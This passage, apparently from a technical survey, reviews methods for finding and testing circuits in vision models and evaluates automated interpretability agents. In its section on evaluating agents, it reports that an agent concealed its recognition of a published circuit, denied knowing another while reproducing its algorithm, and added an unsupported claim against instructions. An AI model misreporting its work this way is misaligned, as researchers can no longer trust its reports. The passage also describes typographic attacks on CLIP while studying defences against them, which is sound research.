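A circuit can pass the keep-only test and fail the removal test, or the reverse. If a network has two separate routes for recognising zebras and either is enough, each route passes the keep-only test, but removing just one changes little. A part that both routes share passes the removal test because the network fails without it, but it fails the keep-only test because it can't do the task alone.

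The results also depend on how the software neutralises a part. It can set the activation to zero, to the median over a dataset, or to the value from a different image. Zero isn't always neutral, because if a unit normally has an activation of 3, zero may act as a strong signal to the layers after it.

### Attribution between two layers

Removing connections one at a time becomes impractical when there are many. If two neighbouring layers each have 49,152 SAE features, there are 2.4 billion possible connections between them. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) therefore estimated the effects of removing each connection in a language model all at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates gradients, which measure the effects of small changes.

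For example, take a unit that responds to cars and receives input from three earlier units:

$$\text{car} = \max(0,\; 2\,\text{wheel} + \text{window} - 3\,\text{fur} - 5)$$

In one photograph, the wheel unit has an activation of 4, the window unit 3 and the fur unit 0, so the car unit has an activation of 8 + 3 − 5 = 6. Multiplying each earlier unit's activation by the gradient of the car unit's activation with respect to it estimates how much the car unit's activation would fall if the earlier unit's activation were zero.

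| Earlier unit | Activation | Gradient | Estimated fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Window | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fur | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for the wheel unit is too high because the car unit's activation can't fall below zero. If the class score rises by 0.5 each time that activation rises by 1, the estimated effects on the class score are 4 for the wheel unit and 1.5 for the window unit.

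The method can also miss a connection completely. If a dog sits in front of the car and raises the fur unit to 4, the sum becomes 8 + 3 − 12 − 5 = −6 and the car unit is off. A small change in any input leaves it off, so every gradient is zero, and so is every estimate. Yet removing the fur activation would bring the car unit back to 6. Attribution is therefore better at finding what activates a unit than what suppresses it.

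### Circuits of channels

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses activation times gradient to find circuits in InceptionV1. The nodes are neurons, and each edge is an attribution score between neurons in different layers. A researcher supplies a few images of a concept, and the software repeatedly updates the scores to select the circuit's neurons.

For cars, the software recovered all four units that Olah and colleagues had identified by hand in two of the layers. It also found more car-detecting neurons in each of the three layers studied. Rajaram and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on CatFish, a dataset in which concepts combine in known ways, and the software recovered these combinations too. These tests are more convincing than a plausible diagram because the results can be checked against known answers. The extra car neurons can't be checked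 this way, and the hand-made circuit may have been incomplete.

This method merges everything the example images have in common into a single circuit. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, instead look for several circuits in one image. The nodes are channels, or MLP neurons in a transformer, and the search runs forward through the network:

1. Software takes the units whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of their activations across the dataset. Each is the root of a separate circuit.
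2. It sets the root to zero and measures how far each unit in the next layer falls. Dividing by the total fall gives the sensitivity score. If a car unit falls by 6, a truck unit by 2 and nothing else changes, their scores are 0.75 and 0.25.
3. It compares the top-activating images of the two units. The share of the root's images that also appear in the other unit's set is the semantic flow score.
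4. It keeps the connections that score highly on both measures and repeats the process from the newly added units until it finds no more.

The search found 17 circuits for a picture of a scoreboard, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by removing units and measuring the class score on 100 ImageNet images.

| Units removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
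|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Circuit units | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Random units | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Units outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

Removing circuit units causes an average fall of 8.6, compared with 2.4 for random units and 1.6 for units outside the circuits. This shows that the circuits contain units that matter for these images. But the circuits start from unusually active units, and removing those should do more damage than removing units that are mostly inactive. Random units with similar activations would make a fairer comparison. All three results also come from removing units, so they don't show what the circuits can do alone.

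The semantic flow score makes circuits easier to read, but it can exclude connections the network uses. A wheel unit whose top images all show bicycles might share none of them with a car unit, and the software would drop the connection even if the car unit depended on it. Kwon and colleagues consider strong connections between apparently unrelated units potentially spurious. However, the sensitivity score comes from a real intervention, so the network uses such a connection, at least on that image. Filtering it out leaves a part of the computation that people find hard to explain out of the circuit.

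Thirty-three people rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for coverage of its different concepts. These ratings measure whether the circuits make sense to people, and the filter favors circuits that do.

### Circuits of SAE features

The residual replacement model uses SAE features as nodes and applies to vision transformers. It has an SAE for the residual stream at every layer, and an extra node for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The edges connect features in neighbouring layers. For a feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, the importance of an edge is

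$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the class score and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. This is the calculation from the car example, carried through to the output, with the median in place of zero.

The software searches backward from the last layer. It picks the $k$ features there that matter most for the class, then the $k$ features in the layer before with the strongest edges to those, and so on. It averages each feature over all patches and skips the details of attention, so the circuits are small enough to read and take only seconds per image to find. As a result, a circuit can show that a "green" feature feeds a "Granny Smith" feature, but not how attention combined the patches.

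The table gives keep-only results for 1,500 ImageNet images, averaged over different values of $k$. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the full method also corrects them.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Neurons, full method | 61% | 43% | 32% |
| Features, simple attribution | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| Features, full method | 94% | 85% | 82% |

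Features clearly outperform neurons here, which is good evidence for using SAE features as the unit. The gradient correction also matters a great deal, because a researcher who used simple attribution might wrongly conclude from its inaccurate estimates that CLIP has no small circuits.

The remove-only test is less informative. Removing the chosen features eliminated more than 99% of the score in all three models, but removing random features already eliminated 78% to 90%.

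The study also tested the arrows by removing a circuit's features in one layer and measuring how much activation its features in later layers lost. They lost about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% in random circuits. The arrows therefore reflect real influence, but much of these features' activation comes from outside the diagram.

With $k = 3$, the circuits are small enough to interpret by eye. The Granny Smith circuit has features for green in the early layers, round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and Granny Smith apples from layer 9. A circuit for the class "freight car" combines features for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet but isn't a defining feature of them.

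In seven classes known to have this problem, removing the one misleading feature made the model better at telling real class members from images showing only the misleading cue. The AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that analyses each class's whole training set reached an AUC of 0.917. Achieving most of that gain with one image per class is impressive, although people had to recognise which feature was misleading.

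### Circuits of connections

A list of important units doesn't show which connections between them matter. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) searches for these connections directly. Its method, Vi-CD, treats each attention head and each MLP as a node. An edge connects a node to a later node that reads its output from the residual stream. All heads in a layer share one input node, which reduces the number of edges to about 2,000 in a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads.

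Vi-CD needs pairs of images. For the zebra circuit, it uses photographs of zebras and copies in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the gap with plausible background. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with all edges in the circuit.
2. Replace what one edge carries with its value from the zebra-free copy.
3. If the zebra score hardly changes, leave the replacement in place and drop the edge from the circuit. Otherwise, restore the edge.
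4. Move on to the next edge.

On a standard ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept almost all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or roughly 200. The best gradient-based alternative needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and the method from Syed and colleagues did little better than dropping edges at random. The last result is surprising because that method had beaten its competitors on language models, but it fits the evidence that gradients in vision transformers are noisy. Vi-CD's drawback is that it must test every edge at least once.

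The accuracy figure covers only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that answered "zebra" to every image would score 100% on zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by joining the circuits for two classes and testing whether the combined circuit can tell the classes apart without further training. They report that it can, which would not be possible if each circuit always gave the same answer.

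The background is another complication. The zebra-free copies still show the savannah, so edges that carry information about it have nearly the same values in both images, and Vi-CD drops them. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, since they want circuits for objects. But in the keep-only test, the dropped edges still carry that information to the rest of the network. If the network relies partly on the savannah to recognise zebras, the test overstates how well the circuit works alone.

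### Steering against typographic attacks

In a typographic attack, words written on a picture can make CLIP misclassify it. For example, CLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as an orange if someone writes "orange" across it. These attacks are a good test case for circuits because the attacked image and the original differ only in the added text.

Żukowska and colleagues searched for the edges that carry the attack, using 13 words that worked well against CLIP. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised output with and without the text. This gives a direction $v$. They then reduced the output $h$ at each patch along that direction:

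$$h_{new} = h - \alpha \max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the removal. With $\alpha = 1$, the operation removes exactly the part of $h$ that points towards the text direction. It leaves outputs that point the other way unchanged.

| Added text | Attack success, before / after | Accuracy on attacked images, before / after | Accuracy on clean images, before / after |
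|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% / 2.8% | 34.7% / 50.0% | 57.0% / 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% / 1.6% | 34.7% / 49.1% | 57.1% / 55.7% |
| Text along the border | 39.5% / 3.1% | 34.4% / 45.0% | 57.1% / 49.9% |

The team chose $\alpha$ to cut attack success by about 90%, so the loss of clean accuracy is the more informative result. This loss was small except for border text, where it was seven points. Steering the same number of random edges reduced attack success much less for a similar loss of accuracy, which supports the claim that the circuit contains an important route for the text.

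Steering along random edges had a larger effect in another experiment, where the task was to match images with captions, some of which contained added words for weapons. Steering along weapon circuits reduced wrong matches from 11.7% to an average of 5.2%, while steering along random edges reduced them to 9.0%. About 40% of the improvement therefore didn't require finding the right circuit.

Two other defences also suppress text information. Rajaram and colleagues removed all the neurons in a circuit, while *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) switches off a set of attention heads with a causal role in the attack. All three approaches help, but they may target different mechanisms, since blocking text information at different points can have the same effect.

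### The missing minimal pair

Most circuit tests need a minimal pair, which is a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. Changing one word in a sentence often produces one. Researchers who work with images have to choose between flawed options, although adding text to a photograph is an unusually clean change.

Noise and blur are simple ways to corrupt an image, but they destroy many kinds of information at once. Cutting out an object and filling the gap, as Vi-CD does, gives a more natural image. But if the object is a zebra, the original and edited images differ in everything about it, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the stripes from that of the outline.

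*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) presents NOTICE, a method for models that process images and text together. It uses pairs of images that differ in one semantic property, many of them from datasets with suitable labels. If one photograph is labeled "goat, lying, grass", its partner could be labeled "goat, standing, grass". Researchers can then copy activations between the model's runs on the two images to find which parts of the model distinguish lying from standing. For text, NOTICE replaces individual words.

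The weakness is that only the labels form a minimal pair. Two photographs of goats on grass can differ in the animal, the lighting, the camera angle and the goat's size in the frame. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of random differences, but not systematic ones. If standing goats usually appear larger, a part of the model that tracks size will look as if it tracks posture. The method also requires a dataset with the right labels. NOTICE can use generated images instead, but these can contain unrequested changes, as happened with the edited bird pictures that Klotz and colleagues used to test SAE features.

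Rudman describes another dataset, VisualCounterfact, with more tightly controlled image pairs. It changes the colour, size or texture of a common object, for example by turning a yellow banana purple while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Rudman and colleagues used it to locate a mechanism that controls whether a model answers with the colour in the picture or the colour it has learned for bananas. But a purple banana is also unusual, so a difference between the model's runs on the two images could come from the change in colour or from how unusual the new colour is.

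The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how information from an image reaches the answer. With pairs of real images, object recognition appeared to rely on a direct route from the image, because copying the activations at the text positions did not override the picture. When random noise replaced the picture, copying the same activations fully restored the right answer. These results are compatible because the text positions carry enough information to identify the object but do not determine the answer when a real image competes with them. A researcher who ran only the noise test could conclude that the direct route doesn't matter.

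Other results are less sensitive. *Where To Look?* (2026) compares two kinds of corruption, blur and the noise used to train image generators. With both, causal importance had little correlation with spatial alignment in most of the models, although in one model the correlation was 0.042 with noise and −0.022 with blur. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that the choice of corruption or metric can change where an effect appears.

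Text has this problem too, though less severely. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a task in which a language model must produce a later year than the one in its prompt. The circuit for this task can change substantially depending on whether the year in the comparison prompt ends in "01" or "00".

Attribution methods such as the residual replacement model avoid the need for paired inputs by comparing each feature with its median. This is convenient, but the median is still a choice of comparison. It is suited to explaining why an image differs from a typical one rather than why the model classifies it as a zebra and not a horse.

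### Do different searches find the same circuit?

The methods are hard to compare because they produce different kinds of answer.

| Method | Nodes | Direction of search | Images per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Neurons | Refines scores between layers | A few |
| Kwon and colleagues | Channels or MLP neurons | Forward from active units | Usually one |
| Residual replacement model | SAE features | Backward from the class score | One |
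| Żukowska and colleagues | Attention heads and MLPs | Removes edges one by one | 128 |

A circuit of attention heads and a circuit of SAE features could both correctly describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Showing this would require mapping one onto the other, for example by checking which heads write the features in the SAE circuit. Kwon and colleagues compared their method with that of Rajaram and colleagues on part of ResNet-50 by removing edges in order of importance. Rajaram and colleagues' method produced a slightly steeper curve, but Kwon and colleagues' method caused a larger total drop. This test measures how well the methods rank edges, but not whether they find the same ones.

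In a vision transformer analysed with the residual replacement model, features for colour contrast feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. Researchers had found a similar circuit by hand in InceptionV1. This agreement is encouraging because the two networks process images so differently, though agreement is also most likely for low-level features like these.

Even the same method finds different circuits when it is rerun on new images. Żukowska and colleagues found 20 circuits for each class, using a new sample of 128 images each time. The IoU between the edges of two circuits was between 0.6 and 0.8. At an IoU of 0.6, two 200-edge circuits share 150 edges. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

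Żukowska and colleagues plausibly suggest that the network contains several routes, any of which can perform the task, but their search method could also produce the same pattern. It removes edges one at a time, so a small early difference can affect every later decision. The overlap also rose steadily as the number of images grew from 8 to 128, so part of the variation comes from having too few images. A more direct test for separate routes would be to remove all the edges of one circuit and check whether another still works.

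A single circuit for a whole class summarises the later layers of a model better than the early ones. The residual replacement model compares the 100 most important features in each layer for pairs of images. The overlap increases in the later layers when both images belong to the same class, but stays low when they belong to different classes. This makes sense, since two photographs of an apple can have different colours and edges but must lead to the same answer.

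Averaging effects across images can also hide a route that matters for only some of them. Suppose 10% of zebra photographs show only the legs, and one edge adds 5 to the zebra score for those photographs and nothing for the rest. Its average effect is 0.5, so a threshold of 1 would exclude it, even though the network may depend on it for the photographs of legs.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

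Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the dependence on the sample of images. Their method works with any search that turns a set of images into a circuit:

1. Software deletes each image with probability 0.6 and runs the search on those that remain. It repeats this 1,000 times.
2. A component belongs to the certified circuit if it appears in more than 95% of runs, with an allowance for sampling error.
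3. If it is absent from more than 95% of runs, the software certifies that it is outside the circuit. It leaves all other components undecided and excludes them from the circuit.

The guarantee covers a limited number of changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one image. With a deletion probability $p$ and a voting threshold $\tau$, the number is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

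The brackets mean rounding down. For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the standard settings for vision, the value before rounding is 1.17, so $r = 1$.

To see why the formula works, suppose someone replaces one image. The software deletes that image in 60% of runs, so the replacement can affect at most 40%, and a component with 95% of the votes keeps at least 55%. Two replacements could affect 64% of runs and reduce the votes to 31%. To cover five replacements with the same threshold, the software would have to delete about 89% of the images in every run, which requires a large dataset.

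Anani and colleagues state that the decision about a certified component can't change within this limit. That seems slightly too strong for the voting rule as written, because the formula protects the majority vote but not the certification. Suppose a component appears in 92% of runs on one dataset, and adding a certain image always brings it into the circuit when that image survives deletion. On the larger dataset, the component appears in 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 100% = 95.2% of runs, so the software certifies it. Removing that image makes the component undecided.

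The guarantee also assumes that the search ignores the order of the images. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the votes come from a finite number of runs. It applies to the certified circuit, not to the one the original search would return.

More importantly, a stable circuit can still be wrong. Anani and colleagues show that certification can remove misleading parts. For the class "digital watch", it kept units that respond to watch faces and dropped several that respond to hands and wrists. This works because wrists appear in only some of the photographs. But if every photograph of a sled shows snow, a unit for snow will win the vote in every run, and the certified circuit will include it. The guarantee also doesn't cover small changes to an image's pixels, which other researchers have studied for fixed circuits.

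The team found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, then measured how often each circuit alone correctly classified images of its class. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and OOD-CV contains objects in unusual conditions.

| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
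| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Certified circuits were also smaller, using 34% of the channels on ImageNet compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. Anani and colleagues take the results as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. But a circuit that is right 94% of the time on images where the network is right 7% of the time isn't behaving like the network. A circuit meant to explain why the network fails on ImageNet-A should fail there too. Removing the channels that support other classes leaves a crocodile circuit less able to give any answer except "crocodile", and the test includes only crocodiles. Testing the circuit on images of other classes, such as logs and lizards, would show how much of the gain is real.

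### Grouping features by hand

Circuits become much larger in models that combine images and text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) studies Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that answers questions about pictures. It adapts the method of *Circuit Tracing*, developed for language models, which replaces each MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder is related to the SAE and learns to produce the MLP's output from its input through a small number of active features.

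For one image and prompt, the software holds the attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed at their current values. The remaining computation is linear, so the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the weight of the path between the two. Even after the software removes weak connections, the resulting attribution graph usually has up to 2,000 features, far too many to read as an explanation.

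Yang and colleagues therefore had human experts examine the features, group those with similar functions into one node, and add up the contributions between nodes. For a picture of Mars, one node might contain all the features for the planet's appearance. The team tested the groups by suppressing the Mars features and activating features they had found for Earth. The later features and the model's answer changed to match Earth, which is good evidence that the groups have the expected effect.

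The way experts group features affects the diagram. If one feature in a group contributes +5 to a later node and another contributes −5, the group appears to have no influence on that node. Splitting the group would reveal two strong connections. Experts can group features that respond to similar images or features that have similar effects on the answer, and these criteria can produce different groups.

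This step is hard to automate partly because the evidence about each feature is poor. When a feature activates on one of the 256 vectors that represent an image, the team has to use attention maps to estimate which region the vector covers, and these maps sometimes highlight the wrong place. A general collection of images also wasn't always enough. To understand the features in a graph for a sea otter, the team added 30 more sea otter pictures, a choice that depended on already knowing what the graph was about.

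Some distinctions are hard to make even with clear images. When the model adds 1 and 2 in a picture, a feature for "3" may help calculate the answer or only represent it. The graphs also contain many near-duplicate visual features, and it isn't obvious whether to merge them.

Computing time is another obstacle. Computing one attribution graph takes about 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful AI processor, but collecting the activations needed to interpret around 1,000 features takes 20 hours. Yang and colleagues consider existing methods for describing features automatically too computationally demanding to add to this process.

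*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) and *ADAG* (2026) aim to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs for language models. A program can write dozens of short prompts that each vary one word, then group the features that react in the same way. Doing this for vision models would require images that each vary one thing, so better minimal pairs would help with grouping as well as testing. Until then, a team could at least have two experts group the same features independently and report how often they agree.

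## Testing a whole automated investigation

An automated investigation produces an account that combines many claims about which units matter, what each one responds to and how they work together. Even if every claim has passed its own test, the whole account can still be wrong, or right but useless. Researchers have tested whole accounts by comparing them with human experts' conclusions about the same network, and by using them to repair a faulty model.

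### Agreement with experts

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), a team from the Technion, MIT and other universities gave an agent six circuits that human researchers had already explained in published work. All six are in language models, so the results apply to vision models only by analogy.

| Task | Model | Parts of the circuit | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
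| Name the person who receives something (IOI) | GPT-2 Small | 18 attention heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give a year later than the one in the prompt | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall what a box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

IOI stands for indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The investigation has four steps:

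1. A researcher supplies the task, 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's parts. The agent therefore doesn't have to find the circuit.
2. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, studies each part separately. It can see where a head attends, apply the logit lens to the head's output and copy activations between prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per part, over four or five rounds.
3. Claude reads the descriptions and groups parts that seem to do the same job.
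4. GPT-5 acts as judge and matches each description to one of the published ones.

For comparison, the team also gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked it for a description in a single pass. Both systems agreed with the experts fairly often, but not consistently. The agent did about as well as the single pass, so letting it choose its own experiments brought no clear gain on this measure.

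Agreement is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the judge must pick a published description even if none fits well. In the box task, the experts assigned 40 of the 64 heads to one group, so a system that wrote that group's description for every head would match the experts on 63% of them.

### When the experts' account is incomplete

Some disagreements were due to flaws in the experts' descriptions. An earlier study had described one head in Pythia as attending to the previous word or word piece, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The team then ran the head on 150 samples of general text, and the previous position received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original description concerned the IOI task and may still hold there, but it is too simple as a general description of the head.

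The 40 heads in the box task are a bigger problem. According to the published account, they find the correct object and pass it to the output. But when the team tested them on 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. An example prompt lists seven boxes, so picking an object at random would be right 14% of the time, and all but three heads did better than that. The published description therefore reflects a real tendency, but an agent that accurately described one of the exceptions would lose points.

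Even very careful explanations get replaced. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, a second team called that explanation incomplete and proposed another in 2024, and a third found both incomplete in 2025. An agent that found the 2025 explanation two years early would have failed a test that compared its answer with the experts' explanation at the time.

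### Remembered answers

A language model may also have memorized the published answer. The team asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, with no experiments or web searches allowed. For five of the six groups, its answer included every head in the published account and only two others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

This was hard to notice from the investigations. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terminology. Its results were also imperfect, which would normally suggest honest work.

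For the box task, Claude denied knowing the published circuit but guessed a similar algorithm: link each object to its box, store the link, find the box named in the question and retrieve its object. Few other algorithms would solve the task, so a plausible guess has a good chance of matching what the experts wrote.

To find out whether Claude used its evidence at all, the team mixed noise into the experimental results for the IOI task:

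$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{true result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy hardly changed at low noise levels but dropped substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. Noise should make little difference if Claude worked purely from memory, so memory can't fully explain the accuracy.

The stability at low noise is weak evidence either way. Suppose the true result gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.6$, "Mary" keeps 0.36, while shuffling gives some random word 0.54. The random word changes from prompt to prompt, but the correct name consistently ranks second, so a careful reader could work out what happened without remembering anything.

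Testing an agent on the curve circuit of InceptionV1 would raise the same suspicion, since Olah and colleagues published their account of it in 2020. Planted answers avoid the problem if they are new, and so do unpublished research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

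### What the final answer leaves out

Comparing conclusions ignores how an investigator reached them. In the IOI task, the agent checked whether a head also worked with verbs other than "gave", and with a company and a client in place of two people. The single-pass system couldn't do this, but both systems get the same score if they produce matching descriptions.

The published circuits are a poor test of whether experiments help, because a good guess can replace an experiment on them but not on a new circuit. Extra experiments that don't improve the answer there are therefore not necessarily a waste.

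The agent's reports also contain claims that the judge does not need to check. In its final report on one head, the agent wrote that the head works only with human names, a claim it had tested. It added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" given how people interact. No experiment supported this, and the agent had been instructed to avoid unsupported assumptions. A score for the main description would not distinguish the tested claim from the unsupported one.

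### Swapping components

The team's alternative doesn't need an expert account. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). The software swaps each set separately and measures the change in the predicted probabilities:

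$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Once the software has the distance between every pair of heads, it can score a grouping with the silhouette:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

For each head, $a$ is the average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all heads.

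| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, but on most tasks they fell well short of the experts. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also matched the published ones more closely. The exception was Pythia, perhaps because four of its seven published groups contain only one head and so have no internal distances to measure.

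The experts' own scores are low for a measure that goes up to 1, especially in the colour task. Either the members of their groups are only loosely related, or the swap test misses some of what they have in common. For example, two heads may do the same job in different layers, where the model encodes information differently. Swapping them would then damage the output and make them look unrelated.

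A more basic limitation is that the method scores only the grouping. If the agent grouped the heads correctly but wrongly described them all as detecting punctuation, the silhouette score wouldn't change. The team calls the method a proof of concept and doesn't claim it solves the other problems.

Researchers could try the same test on a vision transformer, which also has attention heads, by measuring how much a swap changes the class probabilities. The test would work poorly for some visual units. For example, people group InceptionV1's curve detectors into one family, but swapping a detector of upward curves with one of downward curves would send the wrong information to the next layer.

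### Repairing a model

If an investigation has found what is wrong with a model, acting on its findings should improve the model. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this with MAIA, their agent for vision models. They trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on generated pictures of four dog breeds, each of which tended to appear against a particular background. The test set changed the pairings, so a classifier that relied on the backgrounds would make mistakes.

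The repair concerned the 512 units in the classifier's last layer:

1. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the breed from these units. A penalty on the size of the weights (an L1 penalty) pushed most of them to zero and left 50 units.
2. MAIA investigated each of the 50, often by generating all four breeds in different surroundings. It kept 22 units that seemed to respond to one breed regardless of background.
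3. The researchers fitted a new regression to those 22 units, without a penalty.

The researchers gave MAIA no balanced data (images in which breed and background are unrelated). They compared the result with several regressions that used no agent.

| Units | Who or what chose them | Data for the regression | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Original classifier | Unbalanced | 0.731 |
| 50 | L1 regression | Unbalanced | 0.779 |
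| 22 | Random choice from the 50 | Unbalanced | 0.705 |
| 22 | L1 regression | Unbalanced | 0.757 |
| 22 | MAIA | Unbalanced | 0.837 |
| 147 | L1 regression, tuned | Balanced | 0.830 |
| 22 | L1 regression | Balanced | 0.865 |

MAIA's selection raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points over the original classifier. The 50-unit regression raised it by 4.8 points without an agent, so a fairer estimate of MAIA's own contribution is about six points.

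The units MAIA chose also beat the regression's best 22 units by eight points, but the researchers refitted the weights for MAIA's units without a penalty and kept the penalised weights for the others. Refitting both sets the same way would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of units.

In the last two rows, a plain regression used only 320 balanced images. It matched MAIA in one and beat it by almost three points in the other. The higher figure slightly overstates the regression's advantage, because the researchers fixed the number of units at 22 to match MAIA. When the number was tuned automatically, the regression used 147 units and scored 0.830. On this dataset, then, MAIA's investigation helped roughly as much as 320 balanced images, and anyone who could easily photograph 80 dogs of each breed in mixed surroundings wouldn't need the agent. At the price of a SAIA run, about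 $0.90, investigating 50 units would cost $45.

However, balancing a dataset requires knowing which cue to balance. MAIA's instructions explained what a spurious unit is and what kind of images the classifier had seen, but left MAIA to discover the misleading cue. That could be an advantage when the cue is unfamiliar, but this experiment hardly tests it, because most people would suspect the background first.

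A successful repair also doesn't show that the explanation behind it is correct. MAIA contributed only 50 decisions to keep or drop a unit, and it could have made some of them for the wrong reason. The balanced regression produced the most accurate classifier in the table without any explanation.

### Other repairs

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) had already repaired classifiers on a larger scale. It presents SpuFix, which corrects ImageNet classifiers without retraining or additional labels. The paper's main score is an AUC, averaged over classes, that measures how well the classifier separates real members of a class from images that show only the misleading cue.

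SpuFix raised this score from 0.630 to 0.763 for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to images. Guessing would score 0.5. Overall accuracy fell by 0.6%, partly because cropping had removed the object from some test images. For example, the puck may be missing from a cropped picture labelled "puck", so the original classifier could get the answer right only by relying on the surroundings, which a classifier shouldn't do.

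These figures compare the repaired model with the unrepaired one, so they show that the correction works but don't show how well a simpler method would have done. The MAIA experiment shows that comparing against a simpler method matters. In the residual replacement study, too, a method that analysed each class's whole training set did slightly better than removing a misleading feature by hand.

Medical models are a more promising setting for agents, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applies interpretability to spurious behaviour in these models. For example, most scans of sick patients might come from a machine that leaves a small mark in the corner. Balancing the data would require scans of sick patients without the mark, and a hospital may have only a few. An agent that can work without them might then be far more useful than it was for the dogs. To show this, researchers would have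 to compare the agent with a regression fitted to those few scans.

One of the baselines should be an agent that only tries inputs and observes outputs, to test whether an agent needs to look inside the model at all. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that current tools for reading a language model's internals give interpretability agents no clear benefit.

### How errors add up

Suppose an automated investigation concludes that a classifier recognises gulls partly by the beach. The conclusion depends on five claims:

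- Unit A responds to beaches.
- Unit B responds to gulls.
- A raises the activation of B.
- B raises the score for "gull".
- All this holds for photographs other than the ones tested.

If each of five claims has a 90% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. With 20 claims, it is about 12%. To be 90% sure of all five, the investigator would need about 98% confidence in each.

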